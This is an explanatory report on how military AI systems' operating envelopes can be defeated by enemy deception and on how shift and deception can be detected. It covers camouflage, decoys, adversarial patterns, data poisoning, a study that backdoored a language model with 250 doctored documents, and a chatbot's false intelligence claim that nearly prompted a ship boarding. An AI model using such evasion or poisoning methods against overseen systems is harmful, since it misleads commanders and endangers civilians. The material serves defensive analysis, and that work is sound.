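# How military AI systems can adapt their operating envelope to enemy deception and deliberate changes in the environment

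## What is an operating envelope, and how can an enemy defeat one?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone video, sort radar signals, steer uncrewed vehicles and rank options for commanders. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. Nobody can test the model in every situation that might arise in a war, so testers try it in a stated set of conditions and an authority approves it for those. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system has approval to work and its users expect it to perform as it did in tests.

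Suppose an army fits a drone with a thermal camera and a detector, a model that draws a box around each vehicle and labels it military or civilian. Testers have flown the drone over a dozen types of vehicle, at heights of 80 to 120 metres, in spring and summer, with one make of camera. Those conditions define its operating envelope. The drone is outside the envelope if it encounters a type of truck that the testers didn't include, flies at 15 metres, flies on a January morning or carries a replacement camera of a different make.

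### Where a system may work and where it does work

Makers of self-driving cars write such limits down in an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions the system is designed for. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats, covers environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. Aviation has borrowed the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses an ODD for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing: the aircraft is within three nautical miles, its roll, pitch and yaw stay inside set ranges, the whole runway is in view, and it is daylight with clear weather.

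An ODD records the conditions the designers intended the system to work in, while an envelope records the conditions an authority approved based on tests. The two often coincide. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), combines them in the term "approved ODD", which means the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably.

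Neither document determines where the model actually works. The competence region is the set of conditions in which a model performs well enough. Each model has its own, so two detectors with the same ODD can have different competence regions. Dario and colleagues call much the same thing "model scope", and note that it is theoretical, because mapping it would require the right answer for every possible input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws the ODD as an area that the model only partly covers. Some of the gaps come from the data, for example when a road sign is so rare that the training set has only a few pictures of it. Others come from training, for example when the settings that give the best overall score leave the model unable to recognise one particular sign.

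A system's training data may not match its documented operating envelope. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images from a public runway dataset against their operational design domain (ODD), only 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside it. They could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came with no record of the weather.

A competence region can be much smaller than a good test score suggests. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector much like the one on the imaginary drone. Nearly all their thermal training images came from heights of 80 to 120 metres. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.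 The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same sources, 50.8 on a separate dataset with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on another taken from 5 to 20 metres. The vehicles in that last dataset look larger and closer, which would probably make them easier for a person to spot.

The edge of the competence region is also less sharp than a documented limit. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), a study of landmine detection from drones, average detection performance fell from 65.1% at 5 metres to 25.4% at 20 metres. At 10 metres, performance was 72.3% for plastic anti-tank mines and 17.3% for plastic anti-personnel mines. Whether 10 metres is inside the competence region therefore depends on the type of mine and the minimum score considered acceptable.

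### When the data change

Write x for what the sensor delivers, here a thermal image, and y for the correct answer, here "military" or "civilian". The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs. P(y|x) is how often the object in that kind of image is really a military vehicle. Testing measures performance under one joint distribution, P(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use.

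Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. It can happen when snow covers the fields, the drone flies lower, or a new camera renders heat differently. The correct label for a tank is still "tank", but the detector now has to classify images of a kind that had few or no examples in its training data. An input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and the model may or may not handle it correctly.

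Hodge and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) concept shift. Suppose that nearly every hot, tank-shaped object in the test images was a tank. The enemy then sets out one heated decoy for each real tank, and the decoys look the same as tanks to the camera. The images look as they did before, but the probability that such an image shows a tank has dropped from nearly 1 to one half. The detector still recognizes hot, tank-shaped objects as well as it did, but the relationship it learned between those objects and tanks no longer holds.

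Most research on shift concerns accidental changes. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, situations too dangerous or expensive to record, and equipment used in a country it was not built for. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) deals with drones over snow-covered Nordic terrain. Military researchers have long tested for such changes too. A standard set of radar images of ten vehicle types, from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force, comes with "standard" and "extended" operating conditions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the changes in the extended tests as a steeper or shallower viewing angle, moved parts such as a turned turret, and different versions of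 the same vehicle, but not a crew trying to fool the classifier.

### Shift that somebody chooses

Accidental shift, such as snowfall, doesn't depend on which model the drone carries, whereas chosen shift, such as an opponent's new paint, may. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on models whose use alters the data they later meet, expresses this dependence by writing the distribution after deployment as D(θ), a function of the model's parameters θ. In the textbook attack, the opponent looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that changes the model's answer, so that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). The opponent may have a copy of the model to work on, or may only be able to watch how it reacts. A vehicle crew is already doing the latter, though slowly, when it notes which of its vehicles the drone follows.

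A shift the enemy chooses is worse than an accidental shift of the same size because a test score is an average. Suppose the detector misses 2 vehicles in 100 during trials. It could still miss every vehicle painted with one particular pattern of stripes, if that pattern was very rare in the trials. An enemy who finds the pattern and paints it on a whole column raises the miss rate from 2% to nearly 100%.

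Fresh data from the field is also less conclusive against an enemy than it can be for a change in weather. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025), a theoretical paper on what learning algorithms can guarantee, contrasts ordinary shift with shift caused by the model itself. Under ordinary shift, engineers with some data from the new conditions can reason about how many errors a model will make there. When the model itself alters the data, correcting the model changes the distribution again.

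*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns software for spotting AI-written text, describes a fixed detector as being at a disadvantage because it "moves first". The evader can always win if it can shift its text to the other side of the detector's fixed boundary. That condition is probably harder to meet on a battlefield. Rewording a paragraph is easy, but a tank must keep its tracks, its gun and a hot engine, and must still be able to drive with whatever its crew has hung on it. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much an enemy can change, how fast, and what it must give up to do so.

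### Two things that "adapting the envelope" can mean

If the enemy can move, it is natural to want the envelope to move as well. People use that phrase for two different acts.

One way to adapt an operating envelope is to change the limits of use without changing the model. A commander might bar flights over snow after a week of poor results, or the authority might lower the minimum height after testers show that the detector still performs acceptably at 60 metres. These decisions change what is permitted but leave the competence region the same. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites a 2018 safety concept from automated driving that applies the same idea, restricting a car's operational design domain (ODD) while the car is running.

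In the other, the model changes and its competence region moves. Engineers can retrain the model between missions, then test and install the new version (an offline update), or the system can alter itself while it operates (online learning). Eker and colleagues tested retraining by adding real thermal images from the two unfamiliar settings to the training data. The detector's score rose from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar dataset and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the low-altitude one. Its score in the original conditions barely changed, from 63.3 to 63.8. The low-altitude images seem harder, since even a detector trained on them does less well there than elsewhere, but the lack of such images in the original training data accounted for more than 26 points of the shortfall.

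Changing a model does not automatically change the conditions in which it is approved for use. A retrained detector may work at 15 metres but still be approved only down to 80, or it may perform worse than before in some conditions for which it is still approved. The old test results apply to the previous model, which is one reason a changing envelope is harder to assure than a fixed one.

### Three moves open to an enemy

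An enemy can deceive the drone while it stays inside its envelope. The height, season and camera are all as approved, and a person looking at the image would see nothing odd, yet the drone's answer is wrong. The decoy tanks are deception of this kind, and so are adversarial inputs, which are patterns that exploit quirks of a learned model. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, from 2017, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when they turned it round. Kwik notes that a human lookout makes more mistakes in a blizzard than in sunshine, whereas a model might work in the heaviest snowstorm and fail because of a bumper sticker. The enemy needs access only to the scene in front of the system, not to the system itself.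 An ODD gives little protection, because it lists conditions like weather and altitude, not details as small as a bumper sticker.

The second move is to push the system into conditions that its testers never tried. Induced environmental change is an enemy's deliberate alteration of signals, appearances or surroundings to degrade or mislead a system, and much of it is older than machine learning. Kwik mentions smokescreens against laser-guided weapons, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras, and the jamming of radar and GPS. An enemy can also change the conditions indirectly. If air defences make it too dangerous to fly a drone at 100 metres, its operators may bring it down to 15. The enemy has then moved the detector into conditions like those in which Eker and colleagues recorded 25.6, without touching the detector or knowing anything about its design.

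Finally, an enemy can poison a learning system by feeding it false or selected data so that it learns what the enemy wants. This may happen long before the system enters service, because developers short of military images take them from public collections or pay outsiders to label them. Kwik observes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers for labelling in drone projects. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes how an enemy can also influence a model that keeps adapting in use, through the inputs it adapts to.

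Eker and colleagues accidentally produced a harmless version of the effect. In other trials, they kept the real thermal images of the two unfamiliar settings out of the training data, used generative models to turn colour photographs of those settings into artificial thermal images, and reused the boxes that marked the vehicles. One of the generators sometimes shifted the vehicles slightly, which left the boxes in the wrong place. Training on its output cut the detector's score from 50.8 to 46.3 on the similar dataset and from 25.6 to 21.1 on the low-altitude one. None of the artificial data lowered the score in the original conditions by more than 0.4. Damage like this in a new setting would help an enemy, because the old tests would still look fine.

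Civil computer security has terms for two of these moves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of a reference taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. According to an OECD summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy for models that classify or predict. Evasion corresponds roughly to deception inside the envelope. The summary has no separate heading for driving a system out of its tested conditions with smoke or gunfire, perhaps because few civil systems face this.

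### The military delta

Many military systems begin as civil products and keep the design domains of those products. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue that civilian engineering already supplies much of what armed forces need, and that the hard question is what to add for contested and adversarial conditions that civilian developers never had to anticipate.

When the UK Ministry of Defence buys a robotic or autonomous system containing AI from the civil sector, paragraph 36 of JSP 936 requires the buyer to identify the "military delta" in the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the difference between civil and military use. The buyer must also test the AI so that everyone understands how far performance drops, and what new risks appear, once the system leaves the "possibly benign" domain it was designed for. The paragraph recommends, but does not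 require, particular attention to the greater potential for malign action by an adversary. For digital systems, which include much decision-support software, paragraph 38 recommends identifying the ODD and the context of use but does not mention a delta.

When a military uses a commercial detector built to monitor road traffic, some of the new conditions it will face can be listed in advance: camouflage nets, vehicles parked under trees, dust, and armoured vehicles that never appear on a motorway. Testers can fly the detector over these and measure how much its performance drops. But it will also face whatever an opponent does after encountering it, which can't be listed before purchase. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), which concerns UK defence, lists deliberate deception of military AI by an opponent, perhaps using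 its own AI, as an open research question. Eight years later, Sofia and colleagues still included adversarial testing among the things European defence has to establish, with a target of 2027.

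## What have enemies done to mislead military AI?

Public evidence mostly shows what enemies have done to try to mislead military AI. Bystanders can photograph a painted truck, but armed forces don't publish their classifiers' outputs, so outsiders rarely learn whether the paint caused an error. Most accounts combine an observed trick with an expert's estimate of its effect.

### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

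In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, and pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. The broadcaster RFE/RL asked two specialists what the paint might do. Forest green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of Russia's invasion, would be obvious cues for a detector looking for Russian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expected stripes to affect the detector if its training images contained none. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thought the trick might work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks unlike the data the detector was trained on.

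Both were reasoning from how detectors generally work, not from the output of a Ukrainian drone. Measuring the effect properly would mean comparing how often the same detector picks out striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and probably only the drones' makers and users have the footage for that. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation body, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but its spokesman wouldn't discuss specifics.

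A truck that the detector misses may still be hit. One of the drones in the campaign, the US-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator select an object, which AI may have flagged, and then flies itself into it. Brave1 says a human authorises every strike, and Humphreys says a human can easily see through the disguise. The paint should therefore protect trucks most when one operator is watching several drones and relies on the software to point out targets. The stripes may even help an operator studying the video closely to identify military trucks, since civilian vehicles on the same roads don't have them.

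Some drones track a target without classifying it, so paint can't make them mislabel a truck. Scharre's 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* describes a demonstration in Ukraine in which the pilot chose a target and let go of the controls. The software locked on to some pixels and kept the drone centred on them until it hit.

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and crews could then change the pattern, forcing the engineers to retrain it again. RFE/RL reports that recent images show a Russian truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes. That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because another unit may have chosen swirls before any Ukrainian model had learned the stripes. It is also unclear which side can adapt more easily. A crew can probably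 repaint a truck faster than engineers can collect thousands of images, but Russia has to repaint every truck, whereas Ukraine can copy one retrained model to many drones.

Ukraine could try to escape the cycle with a detector that recognises any truck in any paint, but De Cubber objects that a targeting model needs to stay narrow. Engineers who train one on military buses don't want it to pick out school buses as well. This narrowness protects civilians, but the enemy can exploit it by repainting its trucks.

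In 2023, pictures showed valuable Russian aircraft with car tyres laid across their wings. The tyres are meant to make a system miss a real target. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a "classic unclassified example" of concealment and said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top. Moore was well placed to know, and the remark sounds as if it was based on testing, but Moore gave no figures and named no weapon. It is not known whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases as false targets, to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

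### The Marines and the cardboard box

In one American trial, observers saw the detector fail. Paul Scharre describes the trial in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, drawing on an interview with Phil Root of DARPA, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounted it in January 2023. DARPA was developing sensors to warn an infantry squad of people approaching through a city. A squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

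The system detected none of the eight who tried. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for Root to hear, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. The detector had learned to recognise a walking person and little else. Root explained that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon.

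The trial was too small to show how weak the detector was. Four of the Marines went in pairs, so there were at most six separate approaches. A detector that normally caught three in ten such approaches would miss all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). If the Marines were the same squad that had posed for the training data, they also knew exactly what the detector had been trained on, an advantage few enemies get.

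Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. The Marines' method is less likely to become outdated, because it required no copy of the model and no calculations. The Marines guessed that the training had built in the assumption that people approach on foot and upright, and they broke that assumption within a day.

### Decoys and a false radio call

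On the night of 5 January 2025, soldiers at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk didn't know whether their side still held a trench that their men were due to occupy the next day. They knew that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so one of them pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, the Russians revealed that they held the trench. A drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker to check the trench, along with a third who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner.

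The caller tells this story in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, to show that deception can gather information as well as spread confusion. The false message made the enemy move, which revealed their position. An opponent could similarly put out a decoy and watch whether a drone turns towards it, which would give a clue about what the drone's detector accepts. This is an extrapolation, because the caller saw people at Pokrovsk react to a voice, and the article proposes the effect on automated classifiers but does not report observing it. The caller also founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

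The same article has better evidence for decoys in the air. Since 2024 Russia has mixed two kinds of unarmed drone into its attacks on Ukraine, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a radar reflector that makes it look enough like an armed Shahed or Geran drone for defenders to treat it as a threat. According to media reports, half of the drones in the swarms are decoys. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. A defender who fires a $300,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 30 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of that decoy.

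Decoys like these clearly use up interceptors, but that doesn't show that they deceive AI. The lens changes the radar echo itself, so it can mislead a human operator or conventional software as easily as a learned classifier. The article presents as hypotheses that a decoy works best at first exposure and that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will recognise it afterwards, because outsiders can't see the classifiers' decisions. Even a decoy that the software rejects may first take up an analyst's attention.

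Prices favour the defender less on the ground. An inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000. That made sense against a guided missile like the Javelin, for which the US Department of Defense paid about $217,000 in 2021, but a small attack drone now costs around $400 without its special sensors and explosive. For the price of the cheapest inflatable, an enemy could send 25 of these drones at it. The decoy can still be worth its price if it saves a real tank or opens a route for an advance. Radio and heat emitters that cost a fraction of $400 have been proposed, but reportedly nobody has documented their use.

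Large operations combine these methods. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in an operation called Vivaldi, and its commander called deception a key factor. The corps struck Russian electronic-warfare equipment and drone pilots, kept strict silence about its plans, and used feints and fake signatures to present a false picture of the battlefield. This account comes from the victors and concerns the Russian command as a whole. It doesn't separate the effect on Russian software from the effect on Russian officers, and it may be impossible to do so.

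### False facts in the data

A decision-support system combines information from many sources, rather than relying on a single camera, and suggests targets or courses of action to a commander's staff. The best-known is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven drew on radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Brennan Center, a US legal research institute, also lists data brokers and social media, where an enemy can post even if it has no way to reach an American satellite.

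When fewer people process more targets at greater speed, there is less chance that somebody will notice a report that looks odd, so false information is harder to catch. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day.

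In *The Data Is the Target*, published by the legal and security site Lawfare, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the value of military AI systems makes their data worth attacking, along with the networks, data centres and undersea cables that carry and process it. More data makes a system more useful, so armed forces want to combine their own intelligence with commercial and open-source material, but each added source gives an enemy another way in. They add that AI makes it easier to produce forgeries, from synthetic images to fake documents, and that the damage may spread further than the attacker intended because civilians use some of the same data.

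In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, an analyst at a special operations command had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. No enemy is known to have misled the chatbot. Officials called off the operation after learning that AI had generated the claim. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

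This was an error by the chatbot and the people who trusted it, not a deception. It is relevant because forces prepared to act on the wrong answer. Someone who wanted the same result could have tried to plant a misleading document where the chatbot would find it. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone did, and the case doesn't show how hard that would be.

Forgeries circulated during the war. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* describes an apparent satellite image, published by the newspaper Tehran Times, of damage to a US radar base in Qatar. The BBC's verification team found that AI had generated it from genuine satellite data of a different place. There is no sign that the image entered a targeting system, but a system that automatically collects open-source imagery could take in a similar one, and a commander's staff would ask about the kind of damage it shows.

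There is some evidence that propaganda has affected commercial chatbots themselves. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade publication article, summarises research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. One study described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. These citations are weaker evidence of influence than changed conclusions would be, and the chatbots were civilian products. But the Pentagon now offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil.

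The same article describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model, whatever the model's size. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could insert a believable lie about a particular ship.

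### Are the clever attacks worth the trouble?

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many attacks designed to hide objects from AI are impractical. It is the most careful public test of whether an enemy could use adversarial patterns in the field, and its result is reassuring, within limits. In the study's scenario, one side searches for a valuable object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, and the other side tries to hide it.

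The attacks worked very well in computer tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy, then attacked it with varying knowledge of the model. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a home-made substitute model, still cut it to 18%, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy.

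They then attached printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through high desert and woodland, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In digital tests, the patterns had cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors they tried. In the real footage, the patterns disrupted detection only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), above which the camera couldn't make them out clearly. They estimated that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields to disrupt surveillance from realistic distances. These results suggest that the patterns would fail against a drone at 80 to 120 metres but could work against one that air defences had forced down to 15 metres.

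Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would let the detector correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video on average, which is often enough for good software to follow it. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the correct detections would probably come in bunches, for instance when the vehicle turned, with longer gaps between them.

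Cruder methods often worked as well as adversarial attacks, or better. In the team's tests, software that identifies speakers by voice was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a well-known adversarial attack, 56% with plain static added, and 32% at a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Against radar, the team simulated cheap metal reflectors placed on vehicles, and a detector's score fell from 57 to 32. Retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. The reflectors would also have drawn attention to the spot, since bright points on radar usually mean something man-made.

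Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that moving vehicles couldn't feasibly carry adversarial patterns in their camouflage paint. Russia's striped trucks don't contradict this, because the stripes only make a truck look unfamiliar, and a drone has to come close to attack it. The RAND team's patterns exploited the inner workings of a particular model and had to work when seen from far away. The stripes require no mathematics or knowledge of the model, so they are closer to the ordinary concealment that the team expected a sensible enemy to prefer.

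The study also left decoys for future work and didn't examine false information in the sources of a decision-support system, so its reassuring findings apply only to hiding things from sensors. Those other methods may well be easier, since a decoy doesn't have to hide a large, hot object.

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect escalation, trust, the credibility of threats, and the ability to tell who was responsible. It covers disruption and denial of AI systems as well as manipulation. Its premise is that earlier research mostly looked at the benefits of AI that works and paid little attention to what happens when someone interferes with it.

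The two studies are compatible because an attack can be rare and still dangerous if, as with the Chinese ship, one wrong conclusion sends armed sailors towards another power's vessel. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* similarly argues that military AI doesn't create new kinds of weakness compared with existing cyber risks, but that interference matters more once commanders depend on the system. Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2026) also see deception as an opportunity, and recommend in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of it.

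### Common, rare and undocumented moves

Enemies commonly use paint, dummies, feints and false signals. These often work on both people and software, so an enemy doesn't need to know whether AI is involved. Attempts to seed public data with falsehoods are also well established, although their known targets are the public and civilian chatbots.

Direct evidence of the effect on an AI system is rare. The Marines' trial provides some, but the "enemy" in that trial was on the same side. For the trucks and the tyres, experts infer the effect from how such models work. That inference is sound, but it gives little indication of how many vehicles the trick has saved.

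Three methods appear to be undocumented in war: a calculated adversarial pattern that hid a real target, a planted falsehood that changed a military decision through a decision-support system, and the poisoning of a military system that learns in service. The RAND experiments give a practical reason to expect few cases of the first. For planted data and poisoning, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that they haven't happened. Passers-by can photograph a striped truck, but they can't see a forged database record, and a force that discovered a forgery would have good reason to keep it secret.

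## How can a system tell that it is being deceived or has met something new?

A person would notice that a truck painted with zebra stripes is odd, but an object detector outputs only boxes, labels and scores, just as it would for a green truck. Engineers therefore have to add a separate check for anything unusual. The check can score each input on its own, track inputs over time, compare one source with another, or compare the opponent's behavior with what was predicted.

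### Scoring each input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives every input a score for how unfamiliar it is. To set one up, engineers run familiar images through the trained model, compute the score for each, and choose a threshold that most of them, say 95%, fall below. In service, the system flags any image that scores above the threshold.

Most scores are computed from either the model's output probabilities or its features. A classifier gives each label a probability, and the simplest score is the highest of these. An image to which the drone's classifier gives probabilities of 52% military and 48% civilian would look suspect. Features are the list of numbers the model reduces the image to one step before it produces the probabilities, and an image is suspect if its features lie far from those of the training images.

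Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an image shows something new. A low top probability means that none of the model's labels is a clear winner. A large feature distance means that the image is unusual in the features the model learned for telling its own classes apart. A model trained to separate cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what a dog looks like, and may label a dog a truck with high confidence. When Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a feature-distance score detected pictures of dogs barely better than chance. They also tested 14 larger models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images too.

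The confidence scores did no better than chance at detecting some unfamiliar images, including striped patterns. These were pictures of textures, and the classifiers were trained on everyday objects, so the result is weak evidence about Russian trucks. It does show that a confidence score can fail to flag an image that looks striking to a person.

Engineers can try to fix this by training the model on examples of strange images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most new kinds of object but cut accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than ten percentage points. A drone's operators would dislike that trade-off, because they want the detector to keep recognizing objects in snow as well as report the change in conditions.

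Benchmark results are also a poor guide to choosing a detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on seventeen image collections, using models that match pictures to written labels. Every detector missed more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one collection. Some detectors measure how well an image fits its best label, and others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. Satellite photographs fit none of the labels sharply, so detectors that rely on one label standing out did little better than chance on them. Flagging an image when any of the measures was abnormal improved detection. For one common detector, it cut the average share of unfamiliar images missed from 42.6% to 30.5%.

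Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, found that a detector can even work in reverse, usually rating familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 by how often they rated an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50. One detector scored 97.7 on everyday photographs and 31.2 on microscope images of human tissue. A labelled sample of 50 images from the new setting was enough to identify the detectors that had reversed. Although that sample is small, an army would struggle to collect it, because it must include unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones and the army has no images of deceptions the enemy has not yet used.

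A correct flag doesn't mean that the model is wrong about the image. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained radar classifiers on simulated images of ten military vehicles with heavy noise added. They checked whether a feature-distance detector flagged the images that the classifiers got wrong. For one classifier, the detector flagged 92% of the clean simulated images, yet the classifier labelled 91% of all the clean images correctly. The flags were more informative on real radar images from similar angles, where all four classifiers examined closely mislabelled flagged images more often than unflagged ones. But the weakest of the four also mislabelled 24% of the unflagged images. When the radar pointed down more steeply, the detector flagged most images for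 every classifier, while accuracy ranged from 26% to 81%. An OOD detector roughly marks the limits of the training data, and the competence region can extend well past those limits or stop short of them.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score that depends only on the image cannot detect a perfect decoy, because a heated dummy that looks the same as a tank to the camera gets the same score. Such decoys change P(y|x), the probability that such an image shows a real tank, and the system can learn of that change only from another source. Real decoys are seldom perfect, and a score may catch a crude one, but better decoys look more familiar and so are harder to catch. Zebra stripes should in principle be easier to detect, because OOD detectors are designed to find unfamiliar inputs.

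### Following a stream

A hundred slightly odd readings in a row are strong evidence that something has changed, even though each one alone is weak evidence. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose a drone compares its position from satellite navigation with the position it expected, and engineers scale the difference x so that in normal times it averages 0 with a variance of 1. They want to detect a deception that moves the average to μ. For each new reading, the system calculates how much better the shifted distribution explains it than the normal one:

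ℓ = ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)] = μx − μ²/2

It adds this to a running total, which it never allows to fall below zero:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + ℓ)

With μ = 1, a reading of 1.3 adds 0.8 to the total S, and a reading of −0.2 subtracts 0.7. Under normal conditions, ℓ averages −μ²/2, so S keeps falling back to zero. Once the deception starts, ℓ averages +μ²/2 and S rises. The system raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

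A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer wait. Setting h to the natural logarithm of the desired average time between false alarms is enough to keep them that rare, which gives a simple estimate:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / (information per observation)

A shift one-fifth as large takes many times longer to detect. The number of observations needed is roughly ln(10,000), or 9.21, divided by the information per observation, if the system is allowed one false alarm in 10,000 observations. The information per observation is the average climb, μ²/2. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 per observation, so detecting it takes about 18 observations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations provides 0.02 and takes about 460. These estimates tend to be too high, especially for small shifts. With the threshold tuned to exactly one false alarm in 10,000, a closer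 approximation gives about 15 and 220 observations.

The calculation assumes that each reading is independent. Neighbouring video frames add little new information, so 18 of them provide much less evidence than 18 independent readings. The calculation also assumes that engineers guessed μ correctly when they built the test, but an enemy has no reason to use that value.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on data streams from a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted readings and sudden switches between regimes were easy to find. When the lander's physics changed during flight, the best detector found the change only after some delay.

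### Why a patient enemy goes slowly

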